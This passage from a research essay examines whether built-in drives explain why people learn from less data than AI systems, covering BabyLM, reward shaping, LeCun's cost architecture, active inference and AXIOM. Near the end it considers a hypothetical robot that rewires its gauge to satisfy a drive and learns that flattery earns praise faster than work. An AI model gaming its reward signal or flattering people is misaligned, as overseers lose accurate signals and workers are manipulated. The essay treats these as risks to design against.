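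The altered video game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* is closer to a proper experiment. Its players presumably had their usual motives, but they took about ten times as long to finish when the game hid things they normally take for granted about objects.

### Architecture and memory

Design also affects how much a system learns from the same data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on the same 100 million words, with ten passes each. GPT-2 averaged 36.2 on the competition's tests. A version of GPT-BERT that spent 94% of its training on GPT-2's objective, predicting the next word, averaged 43.4. When GPT-BERT divided its training equally between predicting the next word and filling in hidden words, its best average was 43.5. The network's design and training settings therefore mattered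 much more than the mixture of objectives. But both objectives involve predicting words, which is very different from the many specific signals that Marblestone has in mind.

Memory can make an even bigger difference. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes, and 98.6% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. Its training was the same in both cases.

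Some of Marblestone's remarks count against the second premise too. He finds it "kind of crazy" that companies train language models without value functions, which suggests that the models' learning rules could be a lot better. He also mentions a project to build vision systems that need less training because they have built-in assumptions that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. He told Patel that questions about the brain's learning rule, wiring and training signals are mixed up with one another, so ruling out the others is a risky way to argue for any one of them. Prior knowledge and design clearly explain part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much they leave for motives to explain.

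### What fits in a genome

The previous evidence for many innate signals came from the variety of cells in the steering subsystem. Marblestone explains that for evolution to connect two neurons without learning, each has to recognise the other by its proteins, so many innate circuits need many types of cell.

Patel also argued that the human genome is much too small to store what an adult knows, so evolution can't have done the same job as a language model's pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each (Patel said 3 gigabytes), and only a small part of it concerns the brain. But the genome could store rewards. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be one line of code, and a thousand such lines take up very little space.

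Many rewards would fit in the genome, but so would a better learning rule or network layout. Marblestone points out that an eight-layer network takes hardly more code than a three-layer one. A reward for avoiding spiders also takes more than one line of code, because evolution has to build the crude detector that triggers it. The third premise is still fairly plausible, but the size of the genome doesn't make motives a better explanation than architecture.

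### When extra rewards save data

An extra reward can save data when success is rare. Suppose a robot has to choose correctly among four directions ten times in a row to find a charging pad. If it guesses, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets a bonus for each correct choice and can try the remaining directions after a wrong one, it needs 2.5 tries per junction on average, or 25 in all.

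However, the designer had to know the route to hand out the bonuses. Picking one of four directions takes 2 bits of information, so the bonuses contain all 20 bits that describe the route, and the robot only has to extract them.

For potential-based shaping, a little algebra shows exactly what the designer's knowledge replaces. This kind of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the robot's update becomes

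$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Now let U(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Adding Φ(s) to both sides gives

$$U(s) \leftarrow U(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma U(s') - U(s)\,]$$

This is the ordinary update with no bonus, and only the starting point differs. If V starts at zero, U starts at Φ, so the bonus has the same effect on learning as giving the robot Φ as its first guess at the values.

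Suppose the designer sets Φ to the true values along the robot's long path, which are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and to zero at the end of the run. Every step on the long path then earns a total of exactly 0, while the short path across the rubble earns 4 − 7.29 = −3.29 on average. The robot can tell from the first reward which path is better. If Φ is badly wrong, the robot starts with bad guesses and needs extra data to correct them.

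This is a problem for the argument about people, because the second premise sets prior knowledge aside but the third can bring it back in the form of rewards. A child whose brain rewards each step towards a useful skill has in effect inherited an estimate of what is valuable. Evolution produced that estimate by selecting among a vast number of animals, and comparisons of how much data humans and machines use leave that process out.

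If neuroscientists could work out what the drives are, engineers could build them into a machine without repeating evolution. But the drives would save data only where they steer the machine towards what it has to learn. A fear of spiders, for example, would not help it learn to program. The large saving in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where designers gave the agent a separate reward for each object, likewise came from rewards that fitted the game.

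### Choosing what to learn from

Rewards can also save data by changing what a learner experiences. Suppose the robot has to find, to the nearest kilogram, the heaviest load a certain kind of plank can hold, and the answer is between 1 and 1,024 kilograms. If it always tries the load halfway between the heaviest that held and the lightest that broke a plank, ten tests are enough. If it can only watch others try loads at random, it needs about 1,500 tests on average, because it has to see both the heaviest load that holds and the load one kilogram heavier.

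A participant in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly points out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. A language model in pretraining has to learn from text that other people wrote for other purposes. Social drives might further reduce the amount of data people need. Patel gives the example of someone who learns to make a spear from an elder's explanation instead of having to invent it. A child who wants approval will spend time with people who can correct the child's mistakes.

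This is probably the best case for the fourth premise, but it doesn't require many motives. The robot with the planks needs only a desire for information. The Craftax experiments also showed that an agent that explores out of curiosity can use much less task-directed data but more data overall.

BabyLM has tested something like a teacher's approval. In 2025 it added a track in which small models could learn from a larger one, such as Meta's Llama. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and Llama scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity, which gave the small model its reward.

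| Model, with up to 100 million words | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 | Text, with corrections from Llama | 37.3 |
| BLM, the winner of the interactive track | Rewards from Llama | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Text only | 43.5 |

The corrections helped GPT-2 slightly on average. It resembled people more closely, but its score on language tasks fell. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't yet as effective as ordinary pretraining on natural text. Llama was also trained on far more than 100 million words, and those words don't count towards the small models' limit.

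Marblestone thinks the brain switches on its signals at different ages, forming a curriculum. BabyLM participants have often tried a simple version of this by presenting easier text first, but it has not consistently helped. Choosing what the model practises based on its own predictions has worked better. For example, a winning entry in the 2025 small track trained its model more on the words it had most trouble predicting. Still, ordering sentences is a weak test of drives that appear one after another as a child grows.

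GPT-2 got the same grammar score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may be sensitive to something the models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver. If so, a child's interest in certain people could help them learn more from the same words, though the comparison of texts doesn't test this.

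### Byrnes's disagreement

Much of Marblestone's case rests on Byrnes's theory, but when a reader raised the idea that people simply have better reward functions, Byrnes replied that this was not his position. He thinks people can do many things that language models can't, such as founding and running innovative companies, but not because of their reward functions. He also thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for a system far more capable than people, although he expects such a system would not share human values.

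Byrnes cares about rewards because they determine what a system tries to do. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. It gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and if a programmer swaps the two numbers, it gets better at losing instead.

Byrnes and Marblestone could both be right, because Byrnes is talking about how capable a system can become and Marblestone about how much data it needs to get there. AlphaZero reached superhuman play with a very simple reward, but only after millions of games, and its success doesn't show whether richer rewards would have reduced that number. The driving comparison doesn't support Marblestone either. Byrnes uses it to argue that researchers should take brain-like learning systems seriously, and such systems could learn quickly because of their learning algorithm rather than richer rewards.

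### Separating motives from priors

Researchers could separate the effects of motives from those of prior knowledge by giving several agents the same network, learning rule and number of steps, and varying only their drives. Some drives may help only by providing a first guess at what is valuable, so the experiment would also need an agent that is given this guess without the drives.

| Agent | What it receives | What it helps to test |
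|---|---|---|
| Plain | One reward for the task | How much data an ordinary agent needs |
| Rich | The task reward, plus drives such as hunger, curiosity and interest in others | Whether drives save data |
| Scrambled | The task reward, plus equally many and equally strong drives tied to arbitrary events | Whether it matters what the drives are for, or any extra feedback will do |
| Head start | The task reward, plus starting value estimates that favour what the drives favour | Whether the drives work only as prior knowledge |

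The agents would then learn new tasks that none of the drives rewards directly, such as using a tool. The researchers would have to count every step from the beginning, including those of any agents they discarded while adjusting the drives. Otherwise the agents could seem to need less data only because the data used to design the drives wasn't counted.

It would help to run the experiment once with agents that choose their own actions and once with agents that all learn from the same recorded experience. If the rich agent did better only when it could choose, its drives would be saving data by leading it to more useful experience. If it also did better with the recordings, the drives would be helping it learn more from each step. Repeating both versions with pretrained networks would show whether the drives still help a learner that already knows a lot. If pretraining removed most of the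 plain agent's disadvantage, prior knowledge would be the better explanation for that kind of task.

Small simulated worlds would make testing practical, but they suit simple drives like hunger and curiosity. Testing shame or the wish for approval would require agents that live among others and can learn what the others think of them.

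## How a complete mixed-motive system could be built

The agent in that experiment, with its hunger, curiosity and social interests, would need a design that combines these drives with learning and planning. Two research programmes, Yann LeCun's and active inference, have proposed such designs. Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain.

### LeCun's architecture

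LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to minimise its own discomfort. A cost module computes that discomfort, C, for any actual or imagined state s:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each IC is an intrinsic cost, a drive that the designer fixes permanently, such as pain, hunger or fear of extreme heat. Each TC is part of a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. A module called the configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task at hand. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the drives can include pleasant things too. LeCun suggests standing up (for a robot with legs), encountering new situations, receiving praise from people and seeing their joy.

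The critic learns from memory. Suppose the robot in the builder's yard is far from its charging pad at noon with a low battery, and an hour later its discomfort is 8. The critic retrieves the noon state and moves its prediction for that state towards 8. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, add that culture, norms and other people influence the agent by changing the critic, since the intrinsic cost cannot change.

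To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the results with its world model and adds up the predicted discomfort. It then adjusts the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. This is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. It therefore also trains a policy to imitate the actions it plans, so that it can later act without planning.

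LeCun shares Marblestone's interest in how people learn so quickly, but expects the explanation to be mostly the world model, which an agent can train just by watching. Dawid and LeCun estimate that predicting hidden parts of a video or text gives a learner millions of bits per example, while a reward occasionally gives it a few bits. In this design, the drives determine what the agent wants, and most of the data saving comes from the world model. Curiosity is a partial exception among the drives, because it leads the agent to more varied experience for training that model.

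The formula doesn't specify how the configurator should choose its weights, though they determine how every conflict between drives is resolved. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a related controller that decides when to learn by watching and when by acting. They would develop it through an outer loop modelled on evolution, and the data used by each discarded agent would count toward the total.

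### What researchers have built so far

Most of the progress since 2022 has been on the world model and the planner. V-JEPA 2-AC controls robots by planning towards an image of the desired result. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), this planning takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generates pixels.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built a hierarchy of world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, the top level keeps track of the ant's position but loses most detail about its legs. It plans a coarse route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes a target for the level below. Three levels solved 73% of the mazes, compared with 18% for a single level, and used less computation. Extra levels didn't always help. In a block-pushing task, the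 recordings were so short that the three-level model could use only 58% of the training data, and it did badly.

These agents pursue a goal image that someone supplies, and have no hunger, pain or curiosity. The closest work to LeCun's critic is *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* by Destrade and colleagues (2026), who shape the model's internal description so that the distance between two states approximates the value of one when the other is the goal. This helps an agent reach a goal but doesn't predict future discomfort. When LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its researchers have since worked on H-JEPA, but the part of the design that would give an agent several motives is still a proposal.

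### Active inference

An active inference agent describes the outcomes it prefers as a set of probabilities. It then picks the plan u with the lowest expected free energy, G, which *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) writes as

$$G(u) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(x \mid u)}{\hat p(x)}\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{q(y \mid x, \theta)}\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(\theta \mid y, x)}{q(\theta \mid x)}\right]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

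Here x stands for future states, y for what the agent will observe, and θ for facts it doesn't yet know about how the two are related. The agent's predictions are q, and its preferences are p̂. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state. Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about θ, and the formula subtracts it because lower scores are better.

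Suppose the robot's preferences are 90% for ending up charged and 10% for ending up uncharged. Its usual pad always works. A new pad is live only half the time and has a lamp, but the robot doesn't know whether a lit lamp means "live" or "dead". A single visit would settle that. In bits, the scores are:

| | Risk | Ambiguity | Novelty | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pad | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
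| New pad | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | −0.26 |

The robot tries the new pad. If its preference for being charged were 99%, the scores would be 0.01 and 1.33, and it would go to the usual pad.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists as an advantage that one objective covers both goals and information, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds curiosity separately. But the designer still has to decide how much charge a bit of information is worth. Writing 90% instead of 99% makes that decision, much as setting the coefficient β on a curiosity reward would. Some designers also add explicit weights. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated driving agent a weight of 1 on preferred outcomes and 0.1 on information.

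Oddly, the risk term would also favour a pad that failed one time in ten over one that never fails, because the first would match the 90% preference exactly and so have zero risk. Kwon and colleagues' version avoids this by penalising only how improbable each outcome is under the preferences. The penalty is then 0.15 for the pad that never fails and 0.47 for the one that sometimes does.

The standard formula also scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't represent a plan such as "look at the lamp, then go left if it is lit". Such plans are often the reason for gathering information. In some models, the search for information doesn't affect which plan is chosen. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) starts from an earlier proof that this happens when the model is linear and its noise is bell-shaped and constant, because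 every plan then reduces uncertainty by the same amount. Information can affect the choice again if the noise depends on the state, for example if a camera works better in daylight.

### AXIOM

In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) tested whether an active inference agent could learn games from very little data. Their agent, developed largely at the company VERSES, starts by assuming that a scene consists of objects that move in simple ways and only occasionally affect one another. It sorts pixels into objects, objects into types, movements into patterns such as falling or bouncing, and encounters between objects into kinds that do or don't earn points. When something doesn't fit an existing category, the agent creates a new one. Every 500 frames it tries to merge categories, which lets it infer from a few missed balls that it will lose points wherever a ball reaches the bottom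 of the screen.

The team designed ten simple games and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. It compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, which has a world model, and BBF, which doesn't. These are the average scores over ten runs for six of the games:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
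| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |

Across the ten games, the full AXIOM agent beat both rivals in six, tied for first place in two and came last in *Cross* and *Drive*. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as the others in every game, but their own figures for those two games contradict this.

Without its information-seeking term, the agent averaged a higher score in eight of the ten games, although most of the differences were within the normal variation between runs. It also beat both rivals in nine of the ten. So its fast learning came from the assumptions about objects that its designers had built in, and hardly at all from combining two motives. Removing the merging of categories had a much larger effect, reducing the score in *Gold* from 190 to 45. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered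 the assumptions by hand, and name Atari games and *Minecraft* as future targets.

Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, reran the comparison with DreamerV3 and got similar scores. In seven games, AXIOM reached its final level of play in fewer than 2,950 steps, while DreamerV3 was again ahead in *Cross* and *Drive*. The three authors call this an independent validation, but one of them worked for VERSES. Harder tests are only beginning to appear, such as the Pong-like benchmark introduced in *JAXbounce* (2026), which is intended to take active inference beyond small environments.

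### A composite design

The following design combines parts from both programmes and from the research on drives, curiosity and modular agents. Nobody has built it, and evidence for the separate parts doesn't show that they would work together.

| Part | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared world model | Predicts the surroundings and the robot's internal levels | Strong in simulated worlds |
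| One critic per motive | Estimates the future reward from each motive separately | Salt-deprived rats, and agents with four needs |
| Weights set by internal state | Make charge count for more when the battery is low | The same experiments, and simulated animals that balance their diets |
| Exploring policy | Gathers experience for the world model when no need is pressing | Good in simulated bodies and Craftax |
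| Concept predictors | Let words, pictures and memories set off built-in alarms | A theory of the brain, with no complete working agent |
| Rule for conflicts | Chooses one plan | Summed values work if each critic learns from what the whole agent does |

The rule for conflicts scores a plan of K steps by

$$\text{score} = \sum_i m_i \left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k r_{i,k} + \gamma^K V_i(s_K)\right]$$

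For each motive i, r is the reward the world model predicts at each step, V is the critic's estimate of the reward after the last step, and m is the current weight. The robot rejects any plan whose chance of serious damage exceeds a set limit, whatever its score, because no scalar reward can express such a limit. If every plan exceeds the limit, the robot chooses the safest one.

This rule is a fixed formula, but the robot could still have mixed motivations in the strict sense, because it learns from experience what triggers each drive.

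### One decision

The robot's battery is at 30%, and a worker asks it to fetch a tool.

1. The robot reads its internal levels and sets its weights. The weight on charge is the empty fraction of the battery, 0.7. Safety has a weight of 1 and praise 0.5.
2. It updates its picture of the yard. The map shows a ditch near the tool, and a concept predictor forecasts the alarm that a jolt would cause.
3. Policies learned from earlier planning suggest a few plans: charge first, fetch the tool along the ditch, or fetch it by the road.
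4. The world model plays out each plan, and the robot rejects any that exceed the limit on damage.
5. The critics estimate what would follow, and the robot adds up the weighted values.
6. It carries out the first few actions of the best plan, stores what happened for later training, and begins again.

The columns for charge, safety and praise show each plan's value before weighting:

| Plan | Charge | Safety | Praise | Score at 30% battery | Score at 80% battery |
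|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 7 | 0 | 0 | **4.9** | 1.4 |
| Fetch along the ditch | −1 | −2 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Fetch by the road | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.6 | **2.6** |

At 30% the robot charges, and at 80% it fetches the tool by the road, even though it has learned nothing new. If no plan scored above a threshold that the designer has to choose, say 1, the exploring policy would take over, still within the limit on damage.

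### What the robot has to relearn

| Part | When a weight changes | When the designer adds a motive | When the world changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Nothing | Nothing, if it already tracks what the motive depends on | Whatever no longer fits |
| Critics | Corrections, because the robot now behaves differently | One new critic, and corrections to the rest | Potentially all of them |
| Concept predictors | Nothing | One new predictor, which needs real examples | Those whose cues have changed |
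| Exploring policy | Nothing | Nothing, unless the motive concerns unexplored places | It has to explore again |

The saving is largest when a weight changes. Kwon and colleagues used one trained world model to keep a simulated car in its lane and to steer it around obstacles, changing only the weights and the planning horizon. The car avoided all 28 obstacles, though the simulator had to supply their coordinates. In the composite design, planning would compensate for the critics' outdated estimates, but only over the steps it covers.

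Adding a new motive can be nearly as easy. Suppose the workers want the robot to avoid making noise. If the robot has been recording sound, the designer can calculate the new reward for every stored step and train a critic while the robot stays on its pad. If it has no microphone, the designer has to add one, collect new experience, and train the world model to predict sound.

The design saves the least relearning when the world changes. A new wall, for example, changes where actions lead, which every critic depends on. But the robot can correct the shared model with one set of new experience, and all the critics can then practise in it, so a robot with four motives need not drive four times as much. How much it must relearn also depends on which features the model relies on. AXIOM still recognised objects when Heins and colleagues changed their shapes halfway through a game, but when they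 changed the colours, it created new object types and had to relearn how each moved.

None of this reduces the data the robot needs in its first weeks. It has to learn the yard before it can reuse anything, and separate critics did not speed up learning in the tests on simulated robots with two or three objectives. For one fixed task in a yard that never changes, an ordinary agent with a world model and a single reward would probably need less data.

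### Where it could go wrong

The robot could keep switching between two motives. With the values in the example, charging and fetching the tool by the road score the same at a battery level of 67%. A robot on the pad would leave as soon as the battery passed that level, then turn back when it dropped below. The simplest fix is for the robot to keep its current plan unless another scores higher by a set margin. With a margin of 1.5, the robot would charge to 83% and then work until the battery fell to 50%. An alarm would have to override the margin, or the robot might continue its errand and drive into a hole that had just opened. The robot could also wait forever, like the agent that stood in the middle of its maze, unless each critic learns from what the whole robot does.

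One drive could also dominate the others. If the battery gauge sticks at zero, charging always scores 7 and the road 1, so the robot never leaves the pad. If hours of charging fail to relieve a need, the robot should reduce that need's weight and report a possible fault. A badly chosen scale can cause the same problem without a fault, as it did with the ghost penalties in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Rescaling each motive to a similar range helps, provided the designer measures that range over a long period rather than within small batches. Sometimes a drive ought to dominate for a while. Kwon and colleagues gave obstacles a weight of 40 and switched off the term that kept the car in the middle of its lane. Restoring that term after each obstacle cut the car's average distance from the centre from 0.66 to 0.52 metres on one route, and the car still avoided every obstacle.

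Errors in the world model are harder to fix, because a planner tends to find and exploit them. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the ant maze by carrying out plans from identical starting points. Ten rounds of optimisation reduced the true distance from the target from 25.3 to 23.0 on the model's scale. After 90 rounds it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The model picked the best of eight heavily optimised plans 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. With plans from a network trained on real journeys, it picked the best one 22% of the time. Choosing among 100 of those plans, without optimisation, reduced the true distance to 20.2. The composite robot therefore gets its plans from learned policies and uses the world model mainly to compare them.

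That remedy fails if the model loses important information in every plan. In Kwon and colleagues' driving agent, a simple classifier used the model's current state to detect obstacles ahead. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, but only 71% after 15 imagined steps. Without the supplied coordinates, the car avoided no obstacles. Disagreement among five prediction networks was supposed to reveal uncertainty, but all five lost the obstacle information in the same way, so their disagreement was no better than chance as a warning. The study trained only one model, and some of the decline in accuracy may be due to applying the classifier to imagined states, which it wasn't trained on.

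The result points to a serious risk in the composite design. If the ditch fades from an imagined journey, the concept predictor can't detect it, and the robot's fear fades too. An exploring policy rewarded for disagreement would get no reward for investigating either. The robot should run its alarms on what it currently sees as well as on what it imagines, keep any warning active for the whole plan, and compare its predictions with real outcomes every few steps.

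A robot might also satisfy a drive by interfering with the sensor behind it. LeCun requires that the intrinsic cost be immutable, which stops the robot from rewriting its hunger formula but not from rewiring the gauge to read "full". A better defence is to base hunger on the world model's estimate of the battery's charge, which can also use motor speed and the time since the last charge. The robot would then predict that rewiring the gauge would leave it stranded within hours, and the plan would score badly. This only works while the model represents the battery's charge separately from the gauge reading. It works less well for praise, because the robot has no other sensor to check whether a worker is really pleased, and it may learn that flattery earns praise faster than fetching tools does. LeCun's rule also forbids changes from outside, so the operators couldn't correct a badly chosen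 drive. It seems safer to let authorised people change the drives but deny the robot access.

Even if each of these remedies works, the robot's behaviour will be hard to predict. Six drives with five levels each give 15,625 internal states, and the robot may act differently in each. The designer can test many of them in simulation, concentrating on extremes such as an empty battery during an emergency, but errors in the world model will also affect those tests. Separate critics make decisions easier to inspect, since the designer can see in a log that the robot ignored a request because charge contributed 4.9 to the winning plan. The concept predictors are the least predictable part because they keep learning after the tests end. A robot that passed every test may later learn to fear the colour of a worker's jacket. Freezing the predictors would keep the test results valid for longer, but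 the robot would stop learning what to fear.
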